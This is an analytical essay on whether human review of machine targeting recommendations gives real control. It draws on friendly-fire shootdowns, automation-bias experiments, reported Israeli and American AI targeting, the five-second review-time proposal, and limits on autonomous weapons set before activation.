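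Asking the carrier or the aircraft might have revealed the mistake. People could evidently reach the ships by voice, because soon after the shooting began someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us." Some calls earlier that night had gone unacknowledged, though. The carrier group's legal officer was the first on its staff to notice a serious problem, on seeing friendly tracks at 11:25 p.m. where there was supposed to be a cruise missile.

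After the first report of the engagement, the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes, the clearest example in these cases of people not using time they had. The *Gettysburg* had fired both missiles by 11:26 p.m., so even a prompt order might have come too late to stop the second. But the ship had also targeted a third Super Hornet, and during those minutes nobody had ordered it not to fire again. The published accounts do not explain why it didn't shoot at that jet.

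The pilots had only seconds to react. The first crew watched the missile climb and at first assumed it was meant for a drone. When it turned towards them, they ejected, and the pilot heard it explode after his parachute opened. The second crew saw that explosion, accelerated and turned hard. They were about to eject when the motor of the missile chasing them burned out, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them.

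According to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*, the Navy found the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". Crowe had reached the opposite verdict on Rogers in 1988, saying he had no other prudent or responsible course. The Navy redacted many of the later investigation's conclusions, so it is hard to tell how far the standard has changed. The Navy did not place all the blame on the captain, and the admiral who commanded American naval forces in Europe and Africa wrote that he himself had failed to assess the risks building up in the group.

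### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On the morning of 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters during the war with Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) describes the shootdown as a mistake by "Kuwaiti air defenses" during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, September 2026) reports that data compiled by the Congressional Research Service also list the three jets as friendly-fire losses.

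A Kuwaiti fighter, rather than a ground crew, may have shot down the three US F-15Es. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the matter who suspect that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was responsible. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* relays a Wall Street Journal report that a single F/A-18 shot down all three. TWZ found this consistent with the damage to one of the aircraft but could not confirm it, and the defence publisher Janes calls the claim uncorroborated.

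These accounts give no detection or launch times, so they can't show which stage failed or whether a delay would have saved the aircraft. If one pilot did shoot down all three, a single hasty reaction probably wouldn't explain it. He would have had to repeat the mistake or act throughout on one false belief, perhaps that the whole formation was Iranian. If a ground battery fired several missiles at once, the questions would instead be who authorised the shots and how long that person had to decide.

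### Crews that held fire

Investigators study disasters, so there are few records of correct decisions to hold fire. These shootdowns can't show how often crews decide correctly, but the investigation into the *Vincennes* mentions two encounters that ended better.

On 2 July 1988, the day before the *Vincennes* crew shot down an airliner they had mistaken for an F-14, the USS *Halsey* warned off an actual Iranian F-14 that looked threatening. Crowe's review gives no times for this encounter, and nobody knows whether the pilot meant to attack. But the warning worked as intended, because the fighter left and the crew could use that response to judge it. The *Vincennes* crew spent time on further warnings to a pilot who was not listening, and learned nothing from them.

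On 8 June another American ship, the USS *Halyburton*, challenged British Airways flight 147 almost continuously as it was landing at Dubai. The pilot answered and turned as the ship directed. His reply gave the crew good evidence that the aircraft was harmless, but the turn immediately brought it close to colliding with another civilian aircraft. Dubai's air traffic controllers protested, and the American embassy sent a letter of apology.

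## Do people given time to review a machine's target really review it?

People often defer to a machine's recommendation when it contradicts their own judgment, even if they are not rushed and the recommendation is random. Extra time helps a reviewer who has new evidence and is free to reject the target. Without those, she may learn no more about the target in ten minutes than in ten seconds.

### Automation bias without a deadline

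Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe two kinds of mistake it causes. An operator makes an error of omission if she misses an approaching drone because her software did not flag it. She makes an error of commission if she fires at an airliner because the software labeled it a bomber. Requiring a person to approve each strike can prevent errors of commission only if that person sometimes refuses.

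The bias can occur even when people aren't rushed. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the British Post Office, where a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, the people who ran its branches. Officials, who did not have to decide these cases in seconds, found it easier to believe in hundreds of thefts than in a software fault, despite substantial evidence of the fault.

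People can also trust a machine too little. The crew of the *Vincennes* believed a colleague's mistaken report of altitude when their computer had the correct figure. A reviewer has to tell right recommendations from wrong ones, and rejecting more of them won't by itself make her better at that.

The engineer Mary Cummings, a former US Navy pilot, applied the idea to aids for time-critical decisions in 2004. She argued that high levels of automation are a poor choice for work such as military command, where conditions keep changing and no aid is perfectly reliable. She preferred to automate repetitive tasks and keep operators active in the decision.

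### Unlimited time and random advice

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues tested whether people would change a life-or-death decision because a robot disagreed with them. They ran a drone-warfare simulation and reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images for 650 ms each, each marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to recall which symbol it had. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed, and participants answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile.

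Participants did not know that the robot's opinions were random. It had told them that it could process images but could make mistakes, and had stressed that the decision was theirs.

In the first experiment, 135 people took part, and their first answers were right in 72.1 per cent of trials. They almost always kept their answer when the robot agreed. When it disagreed, they switched in 58.3 per cent of cases, and their accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent, little better than chance. In 61.9 per cent of disagreements, they made the opposite choice about the missile from the one their first answer implied. These reversals went in both directions, so some spared a target that the participant had first called an enemy. A life-size robot in the room had no more influence than one projected on a screen. In a second experiment, with virtual robots, people again reversed most of their decisions when the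 robot disagreed.

The averages allow an estimate of how well people chose when to give way to the robot. If their first answers were equally accurate whether or not the robot went on to disagree, they began every 1,000 disagreements with 721 right answers and 279 wrong ones. To switch 583 times and end with 538 right answers, they must have abandoned 383 right answers and corrected 200 wrong ones. They were therefore more likely to switch when they were wrong (72 per cent of the time) than when they were right (53 per cent), but they still lost nearly two right answers for each one they gained.

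Participants could look at the returned image for as long as they liked, but it no longer showed the symbol, which had disappeared after less than a second. People who could have looked up the answer might have behaved differently.

Deferring to the robot was also more sensible than it seems in hindsight. Participants rated their initial confidence at only 55 out of 100 on average, thought the robot had made its own assessment and never learned whether it was right. If it had been right 90 per cent of the time, they would have done better by following it. More worryingly, those who switched adopted the robot's answer without being convinced by it, as their average confidence was about 49 before switching and 48 after.

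Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task as a model of how armed forces identify targets. The task shows that people still follow bad advice when they have unlimited time, but not how often trained analysts would do so.

### Who gives way, and when?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents identified aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI system, and the researchers varied how competent they said the adviser was. Those with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to reject the machine's advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most.

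A short introductory course could therefore leave operators more trusting than before, though Horowitz and Kahn compared different people and did not train anyone. They argue that the general public is a fair stand-in for the relatively junior personnel who identify aircraft. That may be true of untrained recruits, but Patriot crews had learned to trust their system, and a survey of the public can't measure the effect of that training.

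Participants were far more sceptical in *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethics. They faced moral dilemmas in which saving more lives conflicted with other principles, and received advice from a robot or a human. Many of those advised by the robot wrote that a computer cannot understand morality, and none said they had simply followed its advice. People do not always notice what has influenced them, so these comments are limited evidence of how they decided. The kind of advice probably matters too, because someone who would never take moral guidance from a computer may still trust it to identify a van as a militia's.

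In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, people relied more on automated help when they had to hurry. Horowitz and Kahn considered the effect so well established that they did not test it. Kahn and colleagues are more cautious, writing that time limits, workload and stress can either strengthen or weaken automation bias. A hurried operator might accept a recommendation because she has no time to check it, or ignore it because even reading it takes too long. With more time, she has one less reason to accept bad advice, but she may still accept it because she trusts the machine too much or wants to please a commander who expects approvals.

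### Twenty seconds for a Lavender target

The best-known claim about review time in a real war concerns Lavender, software that the Israeli military allegedly used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. In April 2024 the magazines +972 and Local Call published an investigation based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. In its central passage, quoted in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026), one officer said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp", and that he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male.

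The figure is one anonymous person's estimate of his own practice, not an average from records, and other officers may have taken longer. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. In its reply, the military did not say how long analysts actually took.

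If the officer's account is accurate, the main problem was that he checked only the target's sex. People can usually tell a man from a woman in well under 20 seconds. But according to the same investigation, about 10 per cent of the software's identifications were wrong, and some of the people wrongly identified had only a loose connection to militant groups or none at all. Suppose the software marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 95 of those 100 are men. A reviewer who checks only the target's sex, without error, stops five wrongful strikes and lets 95 through. Giving her twice as long would not change that result unless she also checked whether the men were militants.

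Amoroso and colleagues also cite an earlier investigation by the same magazines into another Israeli system, Habsora, or "the Gospel". An anonymous source compared the work to a factory and said superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. The number of targets had reportedly risen from 50 a year to 100 a day.

Amoroso and colleagues call this an induced scarcity of time, because commanders created it. They contrast it with a nuclear attack, where the missiles' flight time typically leaves less than 30 minutes regardless of what commanders order. They conclude that the targeting practice in Gaza broke the legal duty to take precautions in attack. That conclusion depends on how reliable the anonymous accounts are, and the remarks about the factory and the 20 seconds concern different systems.

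### What is known about the Iran war?

American forces used AI in the 2026 war with Iran. Brad Cooper, the admiral who had described decisions of nine to 15 seconds in the Red Sea, was by then head of US Central Command. In a video message in March, he confirmed that they were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift through data in seconds and help leaders decide faster. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) cites an NBC News report that the military was identifying potential targets with software from the data company Palantir, which relied partly on Anthropic's Claude models.

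It is much less clear how people reviewed those targets. One strike hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 175 people, mostly children. The New York Times reported that Pentagon investigators had preliminarily concluded that American forces were responsible. The forces had been attacking an Iranian base next door that had once included the school building.

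More than 120 House Democrats then asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth whether the military had used AI, including its Maven Smart System, to identify the school as a target, and whether a person had verified the result. The press reports do not show whether either happened, or how long anyone looked at the target. If the mistake came from an old record of the base, studying that record for longer would not have revealed it, but a recent photograph might have.

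Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, writes that the United States and Israel claimed to have hit 4,000 targets in the first four days of the war. She warns that AI could produce targets faster than people can verify them, and argues for binding rules on autonomous weapons. The claimed total averages one target every 86 seconds, but each approval may have taken longer, because many teams can work at once and planners may have studied some targets long before the war.

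On 16 September 2026, members of the US Congress held a hearing on military AI. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None represented the Pentagon. Their testimony offers informed opinion about why approval might fail, but no inside account of how officers approved strikes in Iran.

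A week later, Briseño (2026) reported in *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* that Democratic lawmakers had written to defence officials. The lawmakers feared that the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead of governing it, and that this "may have" led to faulty operations. Six months after the questions about Minab, they were still asking for an investigation.

Poor records could make such an investigation difficult. Hehir writes that the Pentagon, when asked about reported AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024, said it could not determine whether AI had played a part. If officials cannot tell whether software proposed a target, they cannot work out how often reviewers rejected its proposals.

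### How many reviewers would 1,000 targets need?

Reviewing 1,000 recommendations would take one person 5.6 hours at 20 seconds each, or 167 hours at ten minutes each.

| Time per recommendation | Person-hours for 1,000 | Reviewers needed, working eight hours each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 167 | 21 |
| 1 hour | 1,000 | 125 |

The claimed rate at the start of the Iran war was about 1,000 targets a day. Twenty-one people could review each target for ten minutes, and 42 could give each one two separate ten-minute reviews. The real number would be higher, since people need breaks and have to consult lawyers and other specialists. Even so, a large military could find a few dozen more analysts, so it would not have to accept 20-second reviews just because of the number of targets.

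The staffing problem gets harder if all the targets need a decision at once. Hehir mentions a reported American aim of 1,000 strikes in an hour. If the recommendations also arrived within that hour, ten-minute reviews would occupy 167 people for the full hour. Planners could avoid this by reviewing fixed targets, such as bunkers, days earlier.

Whether the extra hours are worthwhile depends on what reviewers do with them. Suppose again that 100 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and that a 20-second check stops five of them. If a ten-minute review with fresh evidence stops 60, the extra 161 hours prevent 55 wrongful strikes, or about three hours for each strike prevented. If reviewers spend the ten minutes rereading the machine's summary and stop only ten, their timesheets would be the same, but the extra hours would prevent only five wrongful strikes, or about 32 hours for each.

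Ukraine's Avengers software can find even more potential targets, up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. The software identifies them from drone and camera pictures, and people then validate the identifications. Checking that many would take 67 hours a week at 20 seconds each, and 2,000 hours, or the full-time work of 50 people, at ten minutes each. Not every target needs ten minutes, because an analyst can confirm a tank in an open field much faster than she can establish who is inside a house. A unit could therefore save most of its time for the difficult cases.

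Another way to reduce the load is to stop asking for approval where it does little good. According to the same article, Ukraine's Octopus interceptor is designed to destroy incoming drones without a person approving each shot, because waiting for approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths. This frees people for other decisions but removes the last check on whether a drone is hostile.

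### What a reviewer needs besides time

A reviewer can catch a machine's mistakes only if she has evidence that is not wrong in the same way. Suppose she can compare each of the 1,000 recommendations with recent drone footage, which is right 80 per cent of the time. The footage supports 720 of the 900 correct recommendations and 20 of the 100 wrong ones. If she refuses every target that the footage does not support, wrongful strikes fall from 100 to 20. If she has only a second screen showing the intercepted call that misled the software, she will probably make the same mistake and stop hardly any of the wrongful strikes.

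She also needs the authority to refuse, because even a good reviewer wrongly refuses many targets. In the footage example, she refuses 260 targets, of which 180 are genuine. Her refusals prevent 80 wrongful strikes, but a commander who looked only at the refusals would find that more than two-thirds were wrong. If he judges staff by the number of targets they approve, as the source in the Habsora investigation alleged, she will soon stop objecting.

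Amoroso and colleagues point out that an operator who wrongly overrides the machine will be blamed personally, while one who follows a bad recommendation can blame the software. A reviewer who expects this has another reason to approve doubtful targets, however long she has to think about them.

Seeing why the machine chose the target also helps the reviewer. If she knows only that the software is right 90 per cent of the time, she cannot tell which recommendations are wrong. If it shows that it marked a man because of calls from his phone, she can check whether somebody else has been using the phone. Many AI systems cannot explain their recommendations in a form that people can follow, and a neat explanation might make a wrong recommendation more convincing.

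Studying the reasons can take as long as or longer than the time the machine saved. Amoroso and colleagues make this point about AI in nuclear early warning. If software cuts the analysis of a possible missile launch from six minutes to one, but checking its answer takes seven, leaders have two minutes less to decide than before.

A recommendation may also contain several claims that need separate checks. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for United Nations talks, describes armed forces using AI to help choose targets, decide what force to use and estimate the likely harm to civilians. A reviewer might correctly confirm that a man is a militant and still approve an unlawful strike because the software missed two families living upstairs.

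Even a reviewer with all of this needs a manageable workload. Ten minutes per target means 48 targets in an eight-hour shift, and she may be less careful with the last than with the first. She also needs to be able to pause the queue when a case is difficult. If the next recommendation arrives after ten minutes whether or not she has finished, she has to rush one of the two cases or leave it undecided.

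Commanders can't tell from approval rates whether reviewers are catching errors. A reviewer who approves 99 per cent of recommendations may be careless, or the software may be right 99 per cent of the time. Commanders could find out by mixing known false targets into the queue, with safeguards to ensure that nobody could fire at them. If reviewers approved 45 out of 50 false targets, the review would be failing, even if a log showed that they had spent ten minutes on each.

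## Should control rest on a minimum review time or on limits set in advance?

Neither American policy nor any treaty sets how many seconds a person must have before a weapon fires. In April 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed that Congress set a minimum of five, but the evidence for that number is weak. The main alternative is to limit in advance what a weapon may attack, where, for how long and how many times. These limits can prevent more mistakes, but they work badly if circumstances change after someone activates the weapon.

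### What American policy requires

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate" or set a minimum time. As ARI points out, an operator could comply by approving a recommendation she had only scanned. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the phrase from the 2012 version without clarifying it. The vague wording has some use because it covers both a ship's captain, who may have to do most of his thinking before a missile appears, and an analyst who can think after spotting a parked truck. But neither can use it to tell when the time is too short.

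The Department of Defense directive is more specific about limits. It requires testing to show that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time frame and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If the weapon can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. The directive doesn't cap the time or area they may intend, so a commander who meant a weapon to hunt across a whole province for a week would satisfy this clause.

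Three senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. Operator-supervised weapons can skip this review if they defend a base or a crewed vehicle or ship against very sudden or very large attacks, and if they select only objects as targets. The exemption therefore covers a ship's gun that shoots down missiles but not a sentry gun that selects people and fires at them. Exempt weapons must still meet the requirement for human judgment.

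This policy may already be changing. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. It calls for controllable systems, meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action "as needed", but contains nothing about how long that might take. It is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline.

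Congress has considered going further. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that would write the phrase about human judgment into law. Weapons would need a way for people to intervene or end an engagement. The Pentagon would have to record the data and logic behind target selection and keep a register of failures and near misses. Liang mentions no minimum review time, and in the summer of 2026 the draft's chances of becoming law were uncertain. The records would help establish whether AI had played any part in a strike, which Pentagon officials could not say about the 2024 strikes in Iraq.

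American allies use similar language. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Britain's rules call for "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's for "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

### Two more years of talks

Diplomats in Geneva have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, wanted them to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026. A conference that ended on 21 November instead gave a group of government experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

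About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The treaty has 128 members and works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to the procedure, and that negotiators argued over a few words until after four in the morning. Some observers and former military officials now think states should be ready to negotiate elsewhere. That would remove the veto, but the new treaty would not bind the main producers of these weapons if they refused to join.

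Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the experts had agreed on the elements of a possible instrument before the conference, but not on whether it would be binding. Their earlier work suggests that they favour limits set in advance. In a 2023 report, the group said states should, where necessary, limit the types of targets a weapon can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation, but it did not propose a minimum number of seconds for review.

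### The five-second proposal

ARI's proposal would require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. The rule would cover non-urgent decisions to attack people and platforms such as vehicles and ships. Active protection systems on tanks, guns that shoot down rockets and mortar shells, and other defences against incoming weapons would be exempt, because they must respond before the weapon hits. Commanders could waive the rule for operational reasons if they notified Congress. ARI compares this to the notifications that Congress already receives about cyber operations and covert action.

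ARI wants the rule to make human approval the default, so that anyone who wants a fully autonomous attack has to justify it. A delay alone would not do this, because a weapon could still fire after five seconds unless somebody objected. A law would have to require approval as well as the delay.

A five-second minimum review time would also have to specify whose attention counts toward the five seconds. If software recommends ten targets at once and all ten clocks start together, one operator has an average of half a second for each. She has even less if she is looking at another screen when the recommendations arrive.

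### Where the five seconds come from

ARI sets its minimum at five seconds, the middle of a range from three to seven. It argues that people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal situation awareness and gain little after about seven. Both figures come from the motorway study, but drivers in that study needed roughly seven to twelve seconds to work out where the surrounding cars were. The middle of that range would give a minimum of nine or ten seconds. Neither minimum would tell us much about how long a person needs to review a targeting screen.

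For an upper limit, ARI cites the Canadian experiment in which positions on a map were ten seconds out of date, and treats ten seconds as the point at which waiting starts to have real drawbacks. But those ten seconds were the age of the information, not time spent waiting. Delay does matter if the weapon will fly to fixed coordinates, because a truck travelling at 15 metres per second moves 75 metres in five seconds. In that case the weapon needs an updated position just before the attack, however long the review takes.

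ARI's third piece of evidence is the British Tornado that a Patriot crew shot down in 2003. ARI says the crew had under ten seconds, whereas the British inquiry said about a minute. Even if ARI's figure were right, it would be hard to reconcile with the proposal, because ARI argues that with ten seconds or less an operator "cannot cognitively process and override a recommendation", yet recommends a minimum of five. ARI responds that five seconds is the least time that makes judgement possible, not the ideal, and that a short window at least makes a correction possible.

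The five-second minimum would probably not have applied to the Tornado, because Patriot had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and defences against incoming missiles are exempt. The same is true of the American F-18 that Patriot destroyed a few days later and of the jets that the *Gettysburg* mistook for cruise missiles. The *Vincennes* crew believed they faced an aircraft, so the rule might have covered them, but they had already tracked it for seven minutes, far longer than the minimum. An exemption that depends on how the machine or its crew identifies the target will fail when they identify it wrongly.

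A five-second delay could still help an operator who already has information the software lacks. If she has just heard on the radio that a friendly patrol is sheltering in a farmhouse, and the software recommends attacking it, she can recognise the mistake and refuse within a few seconds. She couldn't do so if the weapon fired at once. The delay would help her much less with a house she knew nothing about.

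### Would the minimum become the norm?

Staff can come to treat a legal minimum as the time to aim for, especially if commanders judge them by how much they get through. Under a five-second minimum, one person could approve 720 recommendations an hour without breaking the rule. The Israeli officer who described spending about 20 seconds on each Lavender target would have exceeded that minimum while checking little more than the target's sex. In a later investigation, a timestamp showing 20 seconds would look like evidence that he had reviewed the target properly.

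ARI replies that five seconds is "a floor, not a ceiling", and that the armed services could require longer where civilians are numerous or the target is ambiguous. It also concedes that time is not enough without training, a screen that shows the basis for each recommendation, and commanders who expect people to question those recommendations. The law currently sets no minimum, so a unit that spent exactly five seconds on each target would not necessarily do worse than before, but it would if it had previously taken two minutes and came to see the extra time as wasted. No armed force has published a trial of such a rule, so nobody knows which effect would be larger.

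Lawmakers could reduce the danger by specifying required checks instead of a minimum review time. For a house, the rule might require a recent image, a search of the list of protected sites and confirmation from a second source. If those took 15, 10 and 60 seconds, the review would take 85 seconds. An analyst who had done all three before the recommendation arrived could approve it immediately, but one still waiting for the second source could not approve it even after five minutes. Such a rule is harder to write because different targets need different checks. People can also complete the checks without thinking, just as they can wait out a minimum time without thinking.

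### Control before activation

ARI's second proposal doesn't depend on reaction times. It wants the Pentagon to certify AI systems before buying them, with a document that lists each system's training data, known failures and unsuitable uses. ARI cites Maven, American software that picks out objects in military imagery. Maven's training data came from the Middle East and Afghanistan, so it was little use in Ukraine until developers added satellite images from there. An operator could not have discovered this gap in five seconds, but a commander who knew about it beforehand could have kept the software out of Ukraine until it was ready.

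*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published together in 2020, applies this approach to individual attacks. Before activating a weapon, people can restrict the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements. They can also control the surroundings, for example by using the weapon only where there are no civilians or by warning people to stay away. In the report, supervision during the attack is a further safeguard, which the commander combines with the others to suit the situation.

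A rough calculation shows how such limits work. A weapon is searching for army trucks in a place where civilian vehicles also travel, and it mistakes one civilian vehicle in 200 for an army truck. If it attacks whatever it identifies as one, then

expected mistaken attacks = civilian vehicles per km² per hour × area × hours × error rate

If three civilian vehicles appear per square kilometre per hour, and each has a 0.005 chance of being attacked by mistake, a two-hour search of 10 km² gives an expected 3 × 10 × 2 × 0.005 = 0.3 mistaken attacks, or about three for every ten missions. A commander who halves both the area and the duration cuts this to 0.075, a reduction of three-quarters that doesn't require anyone to react faster.

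A cap on engagements guards instead against an error rate much higher than expected from the tests. If the software mistakes every green farm lorry for an army truck, a weapon without a cap may destroy one lorry after another. With a cap of one, it stops after the first, and someone can check what it hit before launching another weapon.

Restricting the type of target helps most when the sensor can recognise that type reliably. Detecting a particular military radar signal gives better grounds for attack than detecting "a vehicle with armed men". But a radar may stand next to a clinic, so a limit on target type must be combined with a limit on location.

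Unlike the operator with five seconds, the people who set these limits usually have time to study the road traffic, ask a lawyer and find out where friendly units will be. They can take hours, though they may still set the limits carelessly.

### When the bus arrives after the launch

A plan that is sound at launch can be wrong 20 minutes later. A bus of refugees may enter the area, or the soldiers in the trucks may surrender. A truck may now be carrying wounded and still match the target type "army truck". If there is a 2 per cent chance each minute that something like this will happen, the chance that it has happened is about 10 per cent after five minutes and 70 per cent after an hour.

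Under the law of war, attackers still have duties after they launch an attack. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires them to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the attack would do excessive harm to civilians. Neither is likely to become apparent if nobody is watching. A commander who launches an attack that nobody monitors might therefore comply with the law at launch but make it impossible to comply later.

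In this respect a late review has a clear advantage over limits set in advance. An operator who sees the road just before the attack may notice a bus in two or three seconds, though she could not confirm in that time that the trucks are military. But she needs a live picture and a working link to the weapon, and she may have neither. ARI notes that jamming is the strongest practical argument for autonomy, because an autonomous weapon can carry on without its operator, but that jamming also prevents anyone from calling the weapon back.

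Supporters of limits can reply that the authorisation should expire. If the weapon may search for only five minutes before it needs new authorisation, the commander's information is never much older than that. If the link fails, the weapon stops searching when the time runs out. Some genuine targets will be missed, and in the example there is still a 10 per cent chance that circumstances will change within the five minutes. For that reason the ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, as well as on unpredictable ones. During a short mission a tank stays the same kind of target, but a soldier can surrender or be wounded at any moment, and it is then unlawful to attack him.

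### The case against a short veto

Many campaigners reject the idea that a few seconds to object amounts to control. The British roboticist Noel Sharkey, a founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, distinguishes five levels of human supervision:

| Level | What the person does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberates about a target before starting any attack |
| 2 | Chooses from a list of targets that a program suggests |
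| 3 | Approves a target that a program has selected |
| 4 | Has a limited time to veto a target that a program has selected |
| 5 | Takes no part, because the program selects the target and attacks |

Sharkey considers the first level the ideal. It requires the person to understand the situation at the time of the attack, have enough time to deliberate, notice anything that has changed since planning and be able to call the attack off quickly. He accepts the second level only if the person really deliberates about the listed targets. He warns that the third is prone to automation bias.

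He finds the fourth level unacceptable because the short time makes automation bias worse and the attack goes ahead if the reviewer is unsure. Under the law of war, doubt weighs against attacking, because someone whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. ARI's five-second rule would belong to the third level if the law also required approval, and to the fourth if it did not.

A ship under missile attack is a problem for this view. Its captain may have ten seconds to respond, and requiring unhurried deliberation would mean accepting the loss of the ship. Sharkey answers by treating such defences separately. A gun that fires at incoming missiles reacts to objects rather than searching a town for people, and it usually operates from a fixed position or a ship, in a setting with little else to hit. Anews describes a similar distinction in the demands of the coalition Stop Killer Robots,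 which wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the others.

That answer works for missiles, but less well where they share the sky with aircraft. Patriot was a defence against objects, but it killed three airmen in 2003. Campaigners would need limits on these weapons too, such as switching off automatic fire while friendly aircraft are returning. This would protect pilots, but the crew would face more danger from missiles during those minutes, and people on the ground may die as a result.

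### Heller's case against the ideal soldier

In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that critics of autonomous weapons overrate people by comparing machines with a soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and acts as he intends. Psychological research shows that no such soldier exists. Bias, fear, anger and exhaustion distort people's decisions, especially in danger. Heller thinks it is only a matter of time before sensors and AI improve enough for autonomous weapons to comply with the law of war better than soldiers do.

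The shooting experiments on fear and racial bias support his view of people, as does the mistaken report of a dive on the *Vincennes*.

None of this shows that machines will do better. Patriot's computer misidentified the Tornado, and people believed it. Software can also repeat one mistake across many weapons. If a tired soldier misjudges farm lorries, his colleagues may still judge them correctly, but a thousand drones running the same program may all misjudge them on the same day. An average error rate from tests can hide this risk, because the tests may not have included that kind of lorry.

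Heller's argument can still hold despite the objection if the comparison is fair. Armies can test software on a million difficult images before using it, correct a fault in every copy, and limit it to the conditions in which it beat trained people, but they can't do the same with a soldier's fear. His conclusion then depends on results for a particular weapon in a particular setting, not on a general expectation of progress. Until such results exist, a commander has no more reason to assume that the machine is better than to assume that the soldier is.

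His argument is also stronger against a last-second veto than against limits set in advance, because the fear and exhaustion he describes are worst in combat. An officer who draws the boundaries of a search area the day before is not under fire and can ask a colleague to check the map. The officer can still be wrong, as the Minab strike would show if an outdated record of the naval base was the cause, but has time to look for a newer record.

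### Adversaries who will not wait

A side that pauses for a person to decide may lose to one that doesn't. The American targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 makes this argument. According to NDTV, it states that the speed of war and rivals' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", while acknowledging serious moral and legal dilemmas. ARI concedes that a five-second minimum would be a disadvantage against Chinese or Russian systems that attack at machine speed.

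The size of the disadvantage depends on the fight. If it takes 20 minutes to find a truck, confirm what it is and get a weapon to it, a five-second delay adds 0.4 per cent to the total time. If two armed drones detect each other 2 km apart and approach at a combined 100 metres per second, they meet in 20 seconds. The same delay takes up a quarter of that time and could decide which drone wins.

ARI points out that American systems already cope with network delays, and that Aegis and Patriot leave supervisors a few seconds to intervene. But ARI puts those windows in the "low single-digit seconds", which may be less than the five it wants and even less than the three it considers the minimum for any awareness at all. Paul Scharre, whom ARI quotes, has a better reply. He argues that a person often adds little delay because she only has to authorise the target, while the weapon handles the flying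 and aiming. She can authorise a group of enemy drones before the first of them comes within range.

Fast weapons also make mistakes quickly, and speed has no benefit when the target is wrong. A force might shoot down its own aircraft, or fire at a neutral ship, which may start another war. Those who stress competition can answer that losing a battle kills people too, and that an enemy may secretly remove its own safeguards. A five-second pause is set in software, so the owner could delete it the day after an inspection. Limits on area and target type are hardly easier to verify, since they too are mostly software settings.

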